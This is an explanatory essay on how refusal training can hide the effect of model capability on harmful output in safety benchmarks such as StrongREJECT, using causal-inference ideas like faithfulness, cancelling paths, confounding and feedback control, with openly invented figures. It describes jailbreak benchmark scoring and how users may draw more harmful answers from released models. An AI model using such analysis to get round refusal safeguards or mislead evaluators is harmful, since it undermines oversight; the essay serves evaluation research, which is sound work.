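# When refusal training hides the effect of capability on harmful output, and for which prompts

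## Capability, refusal training and a flat benchmark result

People use large language models to write code, answer exam questions and explain chemistry, but some ask them for harmful things, such as working malware or a recipe for a poison. Companies that release these models train them to refuse such requests and test how often the training works. How much harm a model's answers could do depends on both what the model can do and how often it refuses, and a single test score can mix the two.

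Suppose a company offers a small model and a large model from the same family. The small model answers 35 percent of the questions on an ordinary chemistry exam correctly, and the large one answers 80 percent correctly. The company then gives both models the same 400 harmful requests, and each gives a usable harmful answer to 8 of them, or 2 percent. (These numbers, and those derived from them below, are invented.) If we plot harmful answers against chemistry scores, the line between the two models is flat.

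The chart could show the same result for both models even if skill in chemistry affects harmful output and the large model is more dangerous. The small model may have attempted 80 of the 400 requests and got 8 right, while the large one attempted only 10 and also got 8 right. In that case, the large model's success rate per attempt is eight times as high, but it makes one eighth as many attempts, so the totals are equal.

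### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text, and the model learns most of its chemistry this way. They then use post-training to bring the model's behaviour into line with human preferences, as Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*.

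Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three of the methods for doing this. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example requests paired with the replies the developer wants. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning adds to each example a chain of reasoning that justifies the safety decision. Preference optimization uses pairs of replies, one better than the other, and makes the better one more probable. All three act on how a model responds to harmful requests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) separately lists safeguards that remove the underlying knowledge. A developer can filter dangerous documents out of the pretraining text, or try to make the model unlearn them afterwards.

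Refusal training is also only one kind of safety training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had "safe-completion" training. A model with safe-completion training may partly answer a dangerous question, giving general information and a warning but leaving out anything a person could directly use to do harm.

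### What a safety benchmark scores

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) define a benchmark, or standard test, for harmful requests as a set of forbidden prompts (the texts that a user sends) and a method for scoring the replies. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts in six categories, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods. They kept only prompts that the major providers' latest models refused and that a moderately capable model could answer if it did not refuse. Both criteria affect what the results can show about capability, because the first favours prompts on which refusal already works and the second leaves less room for a stronger model to do better than a weaker one.

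The scoring method matters at least as much. The simplest method counts refusals, for instance by searching each reply for stock apologies, and treats every other reply as harmful. Souly and colleagues object that a reply can fail to refuse and still be useless. In their example, a model says with a villain's laugh that it will help, then only chops the user's question into fragments. A refusal counter would count this reply as a successful attack.

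Their alternative gives each reply a score for usefulness:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for an explicit refusal and 0 otherwise. A second language model rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and the formula uses those ratings rescaled to 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0 whatever else the reply contains. A reply that does not refuse and is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. The formula is based on the idea that a model gives useful harmful help only when it is "willing to and capable of doing so".

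Researchers still use this rubric. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces a version with an instruction to lean towards the higher rating when in doubt, which will raise scores somewhat. A convincing answer may also be wrong, so even this score only approximates how useful the answer would be to an attacker.

### Compliance, competence and harmful output

The two halves of the StrongREJECT formula correspond to quantities that one can define more generally. Let capability, k, stand for how well a model performs tasks in general, measured on tests with no safety content, such as the chemistry exam. The compliance rate, c, is the share of harmful requests that a model tries to fulfil. Competence given compliance, p, is the chance that such an attempt is accurate and usable. The harmful output rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that yield a usable harmful result. Then

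H = c × p

This is simple bookkeeping. Out of all the requests, a fraction c leads to an attempt, and out of those attempts a fraction p succeeds. For the two models of the example:

| Model | Requests attempted (of 400) | c | Usable answers | p | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80 | 20% | 8 | 10% | 2% |
| Large | 10 | 2.5% | 8 | 80% | 2% |

The values of c and p depend on how one labels failed attempts. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which studies harmless requests that look harmful, human labellers count a reply as compliance if it directly provides the requested information and as refusal if it does not. Under a strict reading of that rule, the small model's 72 botched attempts would become refusals. Its compliance rate, c, would drop to 2 percent and its competence, p, would rise to 100 percent, and much the same would happen to the large model. H would not change, but the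 table would no longer show the difference between the two models. For this reason, c here includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. A partial answer that deliberately leaves out the harmful part does not count as an attempt.

Measuring p is difficult because it covers only the requests that the model attempted. If a model complies mainly with easy requests, its p will overstate its ability, and a separate exam might give quite a different figure. Dombrowski and colleagues face this problem when they estimate "effective dangerous capabilities", a model's capacity to give accurate, actionable instructions in response to harmful requests. Measuring this directly would require realistic high-risk questions with expert answers. They knew of no such benchmark and thought that publishing one could itself be a security risk.

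They multiply two measurements instead. The compliance rate comes from open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The accuracy comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions on related but generally benign topics. To keep refusals from affecting the accuracy, they count whichever of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability as its answer, even where its most likely reply would have been a refusal. The product is only roughly similar to c × p, because guessing among four letters already scores about 25 percent and picking the right letter is much easier than writing instructions that work.

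Outsiders often see only H or only c. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, developers who publish their models' weights typically test only the finished, safety-trained version for harmful behaviour.

### Correlation, causal paths and faithfulness

Two quantities are correlated when knowing one helps to predict the other. (Statisticians sometimes reserve the word for straight-line relations. *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau, 2025) uses it in the wider sense, as do the paragraphs below.) A null association is the absence of any detectable statistical relation between two measured quantities, but a relation can exist without being detected. A model that gives 8 usable answers to 400 requests could have a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 4 percent. If one model were twice as likely as another to produce a harmful answer, a test of this size would miss the difference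 more often than not at such low rates.

Causation is a matter of what would happen if someone changed one thing and left the rest of the system to respond. Causal diagrams show it with arrows that run from cause to effect, and a causal path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. Two such paths lead from capability to harmful output:

```
capability (k) --(+)--> competence (p) --(+)--> harmful output (H)

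capability (k) --(+)--> refusal --(-)--> compliance (c) --(+)--> harmful output (H)
```

A plus sign means that more of the first thing leads to more of the second, and a minus sign means that it leads to less. Along the upper path, a more capable model makes better attempts and so produces more usable harmful answers, which makes that path's overall effect positive. Along the lower path, a more capable model refuses harmful requests more reliably, perhaps because it recognises them better or because its developer trained it harder. It therefore makes fewer attempts and produces fewer usable harmful answers, so that path's overall effect is negative.

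Since H is a product, its proportional change depends on the proportion by which each factor changes. Between the small model and the large one, competence rises eightfold and compliance falls to an eighth. Taking logarithms gives log H = log c + log p, where these two changes are equal in size and opposite in sign, so H stays the same.

Inferring "no effect" from "no correlation" requires assuming that effects do not cancel each other out. This assumption, called faithfulness, is that variables joined by a causal path are also statistically dependent. In Papineau's wording, quantities that are not correlated are not causally linked.

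Philosophers have long known that it can fail. The classic example, which Papineau takes from Germund Hesslow's 1976 work, concerns contraceptive pills and thrombosis (blood clots). The pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancies, because pregnancy raises the risk too. If the two effects balanced exactly, thrombosis would be equally common among women who take the pill and women who do not.

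*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives the same structure in algebra. Let X affect Y with strength α, and let Y affect Z with strength β, so that the path through Y has strength αβ. Let X also affect Z directly, with strength −αβ. With ε for random noise,

Y = αX + ε<sub>Y</sub>

Z = βY − αβX + ε<sub>Z</sub>

Substituting the first equation into the second cancels X and leaves Z = βε<sub>Y</sub> + ε<sub>Z</sub>. A researcher who recorded only X and Z would therefore find no relation between them, but one who also recorded Y could compare cases with the same Y and find that X affects Z. Similarly, among language models with equal compliance rates, the more competent ones have higher harmful output rates, and a researcher can make that comparison only by measuring c separately.

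The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) cites a proof that, in linear models, effects cancel exactly in only a vanishingly small part of the space of possible strengths. If the strengths were set at random, exact cancellation would practically never happen. The entry therefore treats faithfulness as a reasonable working rule, but not as part of what causation means. Papineau agrees that perfect cancellation would be "an unlucky freak", but adds that approximate cancellation is all too likely to mislead researchers who work from finite samples. Andersen (2012), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, argues that near misses cause the same trouble for causal inference as exact cancellation. With 8 usable answers out of 400, approximate cancellation is enough to hide an effect. Developers also don't set the strength of refusal training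 at random, since they use test results to adjust it.

The company's chart is compatible with a large effect of capability on harmful output, but does not establish one. The line can also be flat because something blocks the effect, or because there is no effect. The chart covers only 400 particular requests. Suppose they were short, in English, and typed into a chat window with no other tools attached. Those features are part of the prompt distribution, D, which is a stated population of prompts, including their language, length, format and available tools. Both c and p can change when D changes.

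Suppose refusal training is less effective on a second set of 400 requests, so that both models attempt 80. If their competence is unchanged, the small model again gives 8 usable answers, but the large one now gives 64. The flat result on the first set may therefore apply only to those prompts. If capability has no effect on harmful output, the result should be flat on the second set too. If two effects were offsetting each other, it will be flat only on sets of prompts where they still cancel out.

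## Cancelling, blocked and absent effects

The logarithmic form of H = c × p gives an exact condition for a flat line. Write c₁ and p₁ for the compliance and competence of a less capable model, and c₂ and p₂ for those of a more capable one. The change in log H from one to the other is

log H₂ − log H₁ = (log c₂ − log c₁) + (log p₂ − log p₁)

This is zero when

c₂ / c₁ = p₁ / p₂

If competence doubles, compliance has to halve for harmful output to stay the same. Only the proportional change matters, so a fall in compliance from 2 percent to 1 percent offsets as much growth in competence as a fall from 60 percent to 30 percent.

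Competence cannot go above 1, which limits how much growth a fall in compliance can hide. If competence starts at 0.40, it can grow at most 2.5 times, so a 60 percent cut in compliance would offset even the maximum growth. If it starts at 0.001, it could grow a thousandfold, and compliance would have to shrink by the same factor to offset that. Cancellation is therefore easier on prompts that a middling model can already answer, and Souly and colleagues chose the StrongREJECT prompts partly because such a model can answer them.

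A chart of harmful output across ten models is flat only if the change in compliance cancels the effect of the change in capability between each model and the next. That requires nine coincidences, compared with one for a chart of two models, unless some process keeps pulling compliance towards the balancing value.

### Three pairs of models

The table gives invented figures for three pairs of models. In each pair, the second model does better on tests with no safety content. The last column shows how many usable harmful answers to expect from 400 requests.

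| Case | Model | c | p | H | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling | Less capable | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 16 |
| Cancelling | More capable | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 16 |
| Blocked | Less capable | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.0004 | 0.16 |
| Blocked | More capable | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.0008 | 0.32 |
| Absent | Less capable | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 16 |
| Absent | More capable | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 16 |

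In the cancelling pair, both models give 16 usable answers, but the less capable model makes about 40 attempts and the more capable one about 20. A researcher who counts only usable answers would miss this difference, which would rarely arise by chance in a test of this size.

In the blocked pair, refusal stops nearly every attempt, regardless of the model's competence. Competence doubles and nothing offsets the change, so H doubles too. But if each model receives 400 requests, there is about a 62 percent chance that neither gives a usable answer, and the chart then has two points at zero. This is a floor effect, a flat result that occurs because nearly every score is already at its minimum. A researcher would have to send each model nearly 60,000 requests to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling. The difference could still matter once a model is in wide use. Out of ten million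 such requests, the less capable model would give 4,000 usable answers and the more capable one 8,000.

In the absent pair, capability affects neither factor. Suppose 40 percent of the attempts are at tasks simple enough for both models, such as writing an insulting message. The other 60 percent require a private fact that neither model has, such as the code to a stranger's front door. Being better at chemistry or programming then doesn't change the number of usable answers.

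Researchers who study causal discovery, the inference of causal diagrams from data, draw a similar distinction. In a linear model without common causes, the covariance between a cause and its effect is a sum with one term for each path, and each term is the product of the strengths along that path. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that the sum can be zero because strengths are zero or because nonzero terms cancel. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) is a kit for testing causal discovery methods on data that break their assumptions. It simulates the two problems separately, adjusting the strengths step by step towards full cancellation in one set of tests and shrinking them towards zero in another.

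The blocked pair resembles the shrinking test. With c at 0.001, a rise of 0.1 in competence adds only 0.0001 to H, so capability still affects harmful output, but very weakly. If c were exactly zero, H would be zero for every model. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) lists variables that always take the same value as a way for faithfulness to fail, separate from cancelling paths.

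### Does capability cause the extra refusal?

In the cancelling pair, compliance falls from 0.10 to 0.05 as capability rises. The table does not show why, and the effect of building a more capable model would depend on the reason.

Greater capability may itself cause the extra refusal. A more capable model may recognise harmful requests better or learn more from the same refusal examples, or its developer may give it more refusal training because it is more capable. If so, refusal is a mediator, a variable on a causal path from capability to H. The total effect of capability is the change in H when someone raises capability and everything that depends on it responds. Here the total effect is zero because the effects along the two paths cancel, although neither is zero on its own.

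Alternatively, a third factor may raise both capability and refusal. Suppose pretraining and refusal training both improve every year, independently of each other. Newer models will then be more capable and refuse more, without either change causing the other. Release date is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together. The developer can be one too, since a rich company may have both more computing power and a larger safety team.

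```
Mediated:    capability   --(+)--> competence --(+)--> harmful output
             capability   --(+)--> refusal    --(-)--> harmful output

Confounded:  release date --(+)--> capability --(+)--> competence --(+)--> harmful output
             release date --(+)--> refusal    --(-)--> harmful output
```

Under the mediated structure, building a more capable model also lowers the compliance rate, so H stays at 0.04. Under the confounded structure, the compliance rate of 0.05 comes from newer refusal training, not from capability. Building the same model with the older training would keep c at 0.10 while p rises to 0.80, so H would double to 0.08. This doubling is the total effect of capability, which confounding has hidden. Only the mediated structure involves cancellation along two causal paths. In the confounded structure, capability affects harmful output along a single path, and an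 association that capability did not produce offsets this effect.

A developer can belong to either structure. It is part of a mediating path if it gives its strongest models extra refusal training because they are its strongest, but not if it would have given them the same training anyway.

Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, work through the algebra of the confounded structure. In slightly different notation, let a hidden variable U affect V₁ with strength a and V₂ with strength b, and let V₁ affect V₂ with strength d:

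V₁ = aU + noise

V₂ = bU + dV₁ + noise

With U and V₁ scaled to have variance 1, the covariance of V₁ and V₂ is ab + d, which is zero when d = −ab. Let U be release date, V₁ capability and V₂ the logarithm of H, and take a = 0.8, b = −0.5 and d = 0.4. Capability and harmful output are then uncorrelated. But if someone raises capability by one unit and changes nothing else about how the developer trains the model, log H goes up by 0.4, so H goes up by about half.

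Yang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) warn in *Statistical and Causal Robustness for Causal Null Hypothesis Tests* that if the assumed causal model is false, a test of "no effect" may give no information about whether the effect is zero. Their example is the effect of smoking on blood glucose in the Framingham Heart Study. The study has no measure of health consciousness, so comparing smokers and non-smokers of the same age, sex and weight may still mislead if health-conscious people smoke less and also eat better.

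Measuring compliance does not show whether capability increases refusal in language models or release date affects both. Under either structure, more capable models comply less, and among models with equal compliance, the more capable ones have higher harmful output rates. A variable that changes capability and has no other connection to refusal would help distinguish the two. Pretraining compute might serve, if it varies among models that one developer releases on the same day with the same refusal training. The models pretrained with more compute will refuse more if capability increases refusal, but not if release date affects both.

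Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, analyses a four-variable model of this sort, in which one variable may be either a mediator or a confounder and another affects the cause from outside. If the outside variable has almost no influence on the cause, data cannot distinguish the two structures, but the effects they imply differ by a fixed amount. A confidence interval valid under both structures then cannot shrink, however large the sample. Zhao attributes the difficulty to using a single interval, which must cover everything between the two values. A pair of short intervals would stay informative. For the two models in the table, the accurate summary would be that extra capability either leaves H unchanged or doubles it, because a range from no change to a doubling would include many values that neither structure implies.

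### Hesslow's example in equations

Hesslow's case of contraceptive pills and thrombosis has the mediated structure, with pregnancy as the mediator. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, write it as a linear system. Let X stand for taking the pill, Z for pregnancy and Y for thrombosis. Leaving out random noise,

Z = αX

Y = βZ − γX

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = (αβ − γ)X, so X and Y are unrelated when γ = αβ. The pill prevents pregnancy, so α is negative, and pregnancy raises the risk of thrombosis, so β is positive. Their product is negative, so γ must also be negative for the effects to cancel, which makes the direct effect, −γX, positive. With invented strengths of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, the pill lowers the risk by 0.3 through preventing pregnancy. If γ is −0.3, the pill also directly raises the risk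 by 0.3, so its total effect is zero.

The same equations describe the cancelling pair of models if X is capability, Z is log c and Y is log H. Because log H = log c + log p, the strength β is 1, and −γ is the rate at which log p rises with capability. If the two models differ by one unit of capability, α is −log 2 and −γ is log 2.

Data on these three variables alone cannot reveal the cancellation. In Hesslow's example, pills and thrombosis are unrelated among women as a whole but related among women with the same pregnancy status. As Marx and colleagues point out, the same pattern would appear if X and Y were unconnected causes of Z, which here would mean that thrombosis causes pregnancy. A doctor would immediately reject that explanation, but only by using knowledge about pregnancy that is not in the data.

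Knowing the order of the variables removes the ambiguity. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, show that in a three-variable linear model, a researcher who knows the order can test each causal strength separately, without assuming faithfulness. For language models the order is fairly clear, since a model gets most of its capability in pretraining, learns to refuse afterwards and produces harmful output only when someone uses it. A researcher who has measured refusal can therefore estimate the two paths one at a time. Confounders such as release date remain a problem, because the linear model that Uhler and colleagues analyse has no hidden common causes.

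### Exact and near cancellation

Uhler and colleagues use the same three-variable model to explain why exact cancellation is so improbable. Call the causal strengths a₁₂, a₂₃ and a₁₃, where the numbers show which variable affects which. The covariance between the first variable and the last is then

a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃

Suppose each strength lies between −1 and 1, so that every possible model is a point in a cube. For any given a₁₂ and a₂₃, only one value of a₁₃ makes the covariance zero, so the points where the effects cancel form a curved sheet inside the cube. The sheet has area but no volume, so it has measure zero. If someone picks a point at random from the cube, the probability that it lies on the sheet is zero, even though the sheet contains infinitely many points.

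Spirtes and colleagues proved in 1993 that this holds for linear models of any size with normally distributed noise, and Meek (1995), in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*, extended the result to variables with a finite number of values. Boeken and colleagues prove that, for causal diagrams with almost any kind of variable, every unfaithful model has faithful models arbitrarily close to it, and a faithful model stays faithful under any small enough change.

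How reassuring this is depends on where the strengths come from. In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, Zhang and Spirtes (2003) note that any smooth prior distribution over the strengths gives exact cancellation a probability of zero, where "smooth" means that the distribution assigns no positive probability to a set with zero volume. Andersen, quoted in *When Dependence Disappears*, objects that in living systems that maintain an equilibrium, the strengths are "disproportionately likely to be centered around the balanced values". Developers who tune refusal training to test results might produce similar clustering.

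The argument is also weaker than it seems, because an absent effect has measure zero too. The points where a₁₃ is exactly 0 form another sheet in the cube, and a random draw is just as certain to miss it. So volume alone gives no reason to prefer "no effect" to "two effects that cancel" as the explanation of a flat chart. Soares and colleagues discuss the usual reply, that a strength of zero can follow from the structure of the system when no mechanism connects the two variables, whereas nothing in the structure makes d equal to −ab. They accept this reply only in some cases. It works for requests such as the insulting message, where extra skill doesn't improve the answer. It is much less convincing for a request to plan a chemical synthesis, since knowing more chemistry obviously helps a model give a better answer.

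A researcher with a finite sample cannot tell a correlation of zero from a very small one, so the region to worry about is the sheet plus a layer on either side of it, and that layer does have volume. In the three-variable model, if each strength is a random number between −1 and 1 and the noise terms have variance 1, the correlation between the first variable and the last is within 0.1 of zero in about one draw out of nine. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 with 80 percent probability takes nearly 800 cases, and few comparisons of language models include close to that many.

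Larger systems have more sheets. Uhler and colleagues generated random ten-variable diagrams in which each variable had about two direct connections. In about 90 percent of them, at least one pair of causally connected variables had a correlation below 0.01, either overall or with other variables held fixed. That figure overstates the danger for any single chart, because it counts a diagram as a failure if any of its many correlations is too small. In another simulation, closer to the case of capability and refusal, they excluded weak causal strengths to test whether small correlations arose only where the effects were small. This removed much of the problem in diagrams with a single route between any two variables, but made hardly any difference in diagrams with many parallel routes, because large effects can also cancel each other.

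A doubling of competence can be hard to detect in H even when the fall in compliance doesn't cancel it exactly. Suppose that compliance in the cancelling pair of models falls slightly less, so that c ends at 0.055 instead of 0.05. H then rises from 0.040 to 0.044. In 400 requests, the expected number of usable answers rises from 16 to between 17 and 18, and a researcher would need almost 40,000 requests per model to detect the difference reliably.

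*When Dependence Disappears* describes another way for a relation to fade, in which an effect changes sign between situations and averages close to zero. In its example, predators reduce the growth of their prey in one phase of an ecosystem and increase it in another. Capability could likewise raise the harmful output rate from 0.02 to 0.06 on half of a benchmark's requests and lower it from 0.06 to 0.02 on the other half, leaving the overall rate at 0.04. The paper argues that this averaging does not require finely tuned effects, but its example assumes that the ecosystem spends equal time in each phase, which is also a kind of balance. It also acknowledges that the result is usually a weak relation rather than none. A researcher who knows which requests belong to which half can detect this cancellation by scoring the halves separately.

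Near-cancellation also limits what a larger sample can do. Zhang and Spirtes explain that, under faithfulness alone, a method for inferring causes can be certain to reach the right answer eventually but offer no guarantee at any sample size fixed in advance. However large the sample, some faithful system is close enough to cancellation to mislead the method. They propose stronger assumptions to fix this. One is that a correlation is never smaller than some fixed fraction of the direct effect behind it, so a small correlation means a small effect. They suspect that many social scientists already assume something like this when they drop a variable because its coefficient is not statistically significant. Anyone who concludes from a flat benchmark chart that capability hardly matters for harmful output also makes this assumption, which is false for the cancelling pair of models.

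## Why training against a benchmark makes cancellation likely

If compliance and competence changed independently, harmful output would stay flat across ten models only if the two changes happened to cancel nine times. A developer who adjusted each model's refusal training until harmful output reached the same level would produce the same flat line without any coincidence.

The argument that benchmark training has this effect rests on three premises. A developer decides how much harmful output it will tolerate on its benchmark prompts, say H = 0.01, or 4 usable answers to 400 requests. It then trains each new model to refuse until the model meets this target, and it releases only models that do. Since H = c × p, a model that exactly meets the target has

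c = 0.01 / p

A model with p = 0.40 needs c = 0.025, and one with p = 0.80 needs c = 0.0125. Out of 400 requests, the first model attempts 10 and the second attempts 5, and each gives 4 usable answers. The same equation holds for every model that meets the target, so compliance falls by the same factor by which competence grows.

The developer doesn't have to aim for this offset, or even measure c and p. Suppose both models start with a compliance rate of 0.40, and each round of refusal training halves it. The weaker model's harmful output rate starts at 0.16 and reaches 0.01 after four rounds. The stronger model's rate starts at 0.32 and needs five rounds to reach 0.01. A developer who looks only at H and stops training at 0.01 therefore gives the stronger model an extra round, which leaves it with half the weaker model's compliance rate. Capability caused the extra refusal by worsening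 the test result, so this is the mediated structure rather than the confounded one.

The target has no effect on very weak models. If p is 0.002, a model that attempts every request still has an H of only 0.002, and the developer has no reason to train it further. Across a wide enough range of models, harmful output should therefore rise with capability at first, then level off once models would exceed the target without refusal training.

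### Friedman's thermostat

A thermostat controls room temperature in much the same way. On colder days the furnace burns more fuel and the room stays at 20 degrees. Someone who recorded only the outdoor and indoor temperatures would find no relation between them, although cold air outside does cool the house. Fuel use would also seem to have no effect on the indoor temperature.

Economists know this example as Milton Friedman's thermostat. The economist Nick Rowe retold it with a car, in a blog post that The American Prospect and the blogger Patrick Durusau both quote. A passenger who knows nothing about driving watches someone hold a steady speed on a hilly road. The pedal and the road both go up and down, but if the driver is good, the car's speed correlates with neither. Such examples are older than the formal definition of faithfulness. *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal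 Inference* (Weinberger, 2023) cites one from 1966.

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulates a simple control system, a device that uses energy to hold some quantity near a set value. In slightly different notation, let y be the controlled quantity, r its target, u the controller's output and d an outside disturbance:

du/dt = g(r − y)

y = u + d

In the first equation, u keeps changing as long as y misses the target, at a speed that depends on g. The second equation has the same form as log H = log c + log p. Harmful output corresponds to the controlled quantity, competence to the disturbance, and compliance to the output that the developer adjusts.

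Kennaway ran the system for 1,000 simulated seconds with a fixed target and a randomly varying disturbance. The disturbance and the controller's output are the only direct causes of the controlled quantity, yet its correlations with them were 0.043 and 0.002 respectively, and he counts anything below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. The output and the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999, although the disturbance affects the output only through the controlled quantity. If developers controlled harmful output this tightly, competence and compliance would be almost perfectly correlated, and harmful output would be correlated with neither.

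This pattern does not depend on finely balanced strengths. In Hesslow's example, the effects would no longer cancel if a new pill had twice the direct effect on thrombosis. In a house with a thermostat, however, a draughty window makes the furnace burn more fuel, and the temperature stays the same. Cancellation that lasts because a process corrects deviations from a target can be called maintained cancellation.

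In a second simulation, Kennaway let the target vary too. The controlled quantity then had a correlation of 0.998 with the target and still almost none with the disturbance. Similarly, if developers chose different targets, harmful output would vary with the targets. A developer that set a stricter target of 0.005 for the model with p = 0.80 would need to reduce c to 0.00625, and a chart of its models would show harmful output falling as capability rose.

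Whether statistics can recover the hidden effects is a matter of dispute. Rowe argues that a more elaborate analysis of the car would only estimate the driver's errors. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) comes to a more hopeful conclusion about a house. Let X be the outdoor temperature, C the amount of cooling, Y the indoor temperature and y₀ the temperature that the owner wants:

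C = X − y₀ + ε₁

Y = X − C + ε₂

Here ε₁ is the owner's sloppiness in setting the controls and ε₂ is other random fluctuations. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = y₀ − ε₁ + ε₂, which does not contain X. But because the owner is sloppy, some days have the same outdoor temperature and different amounts of cooling, which would never happen under perfect control. A regression of Y on both X and C uses those days to recover the true effects, +1 for the outdoor temperature and −1 for the cooling.

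The recovery also requires ε₁ to be independent of ε₂. A driver would violate this condition by easing off the pedal because of a tailwind that the passenger can't feel. For language models, the useful variation would come from developers who overtrain some models and undertrain others for reasons unrelated to how harmful the models are.

### Policymakers and sea slugs

The philosophers Nancy Cartwright (1999) and Kevin Hoover (2001) argued that two effects are likely to cancel if a policymaker wants them to. They were objecting to the view that exact cancellation is too improbable to worry about.

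In *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, Weinberger (2017) discusses a version of this objection by Daniel Steel. A city improves its roads, so people drive faster, which would cause more fatal accidents. To prevent this, the city hires extra police to enforce the speed limit, but it can afford only enough to keep deaths at their old level. Road improvements then affect deaths without being correlated with them.

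Steel thought that a policymaker who wants the effects to cancel also needs a way to push them towards balance, and that random disturbances must not move them far from it. Refusal training gives a developer a way to push them. The second condition is less certain to hold, since a test with 400 requests measures a rate of 0.01 only roughly. But a rough balance is enough to hide a doubling of competence, as in the cancelling pair of models.

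Andersen argues that evolution can produce the balance without any policymaker. Her example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the saltiness of the water changes with the tides and the seasons. Two sets of ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the cells' internal balance steady over a wide range of conditions. Salt in the water affects the cells in several ways, but within that range the saltiness outside is unrelated to the saltiness inside. Slugs with badly matched mechanisms died, so well-matched ones are far more common than they would be if causal strengths were drawn at random.

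Weinberger (2017) defends faithfulness against both examples. He argues that if two effects cancel and this is not a coincidence, something outside the three variables must coordinate them. In the city example, the coordinating factor is whatever determines how deadly speeding is, because it influences both the number of deaths and the number of police the city hires. The usual rules of causal modelling already require researchers to include such common causes. Once the diagram includes the city's decision, roads and deaths are independent only if the effects cancel no matter what the city decides, and they would not cancel if the city hired no police.

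His reply shows that the company's chart is missing a variable. The causal diagram should include whether a developer trained to a target, and to which one. That variable has only one value in a dataset of only finished models from one developer. If the dataset also included versions of the same models from before refusal training, harmful output would rise with capability among those versions. Weinberger accepts that researchers often lack the variables they need, and in that case assuming faithfulness can still mislead them.

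He also gives a reason to distrust cancellation as an explanation. If a causal model assumes that effects balance without explaining why, researchers should prefer a model without the coincidence, because such a balance normally has a cause. This is a good reason to doubt that two effects cancelled by luck, but the argument is weak when a developer has a release target, because the target explains the balance.

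### Is a thermostat a case of cancelling paths?

A city council would probably not calculate the right number of police in advance. It would improve the roads, see deaths go up, and hire officers until deaths came back down. Weinberger noted in 2017 that this version involves no cancellation within the original triangle. The roads raise deaths at first, and the later hiring removes the increase.

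In his 2023 paper, Weinberger argues that thermostats and living bodies are like this too, and that philosophers were wrong to draw them as two cancelling paths. The argument that exact cancellation has zero probability doesn't apply to a feedback loop, because the loop's function is to return a quantity to its set value. A feedback loop can also remove an effect altogether over a long enough time, whereas a cause with two cancelling paths still affects the outcome along each path. For example, turning on an oven warms a room with a thermostat for a while, but Weinberger denies that it is a cause of the room's temperature in the longer run.

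Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, call the general phenomenon perfect adaptation. A variable responds at first to a lasting change in an outside condition, then returns to its original value.

Harmful output would adapt in this way during development. In the example with rounds of training, the stronger model's H starts at twice the weaker one's, but the two are equal by release. Someone predicting whether the next model will do worse on the benchmark can therefore ignore capability, as long as the developer keeps to its target, but capability still matters for predicting what the model would do without its refusal training.

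Unlike a thermostat, which keeps running, refusal training stops once a model is finished, leaving fixed values of c and p on the benchmark prompts. The differences in c and p between finished models offset each other, and a researcher can measure them separately, so "cancellation" is a fair word. But if users find a way to get better answers out of a released model, p rises, and H rises with it until the developer trains the model again. Training therefore maintains the cancellation only from one release to the next.

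### Overshooting and the wrong score

A release threshold is only an upper limit, whereas a thermostat that controls both heating and cooling corrects errors in either direction. Models with an H of 0.0001 and 0.01 both pass, and a developer may see no reason to make the first refuse less. If refusal training pushes every model's compliance down to 0.001, the result is a floor effect like that of the blocked pair, not cancellation.

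Even a careful developer will overshoot the target a little. If each round of training halves compliance, a model with p = 0.60 misses the target after four rounds, when H is 0.015, and meets it after five, when H is 0.0075. A developer that stops as soon as the model passes the test will end with H between half the target and the target. Smaller steps would narrow this range. Developers also have a reason to avoid overshooting, since a model that refuses ordinary chemistry questions loses customers. A developer that limits unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers works more like a thermostat that corrects in both directions, which makes cancellation more likely than a harm limit alone would.

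The argument also depends on what the benchmark measures. If the developer's test counts only refusals, its target is a compliance rate. Suppose that rate is 0.025. The model with p = 0.40 then has an H of 0.01, and the one with p = 0.80 has an H of 0.02. The benchmark scores are flat because compliance is the same in both models, not because anything has cancelled. Harmful output rises in proportion to competence, and the test doesn't measure the increase.

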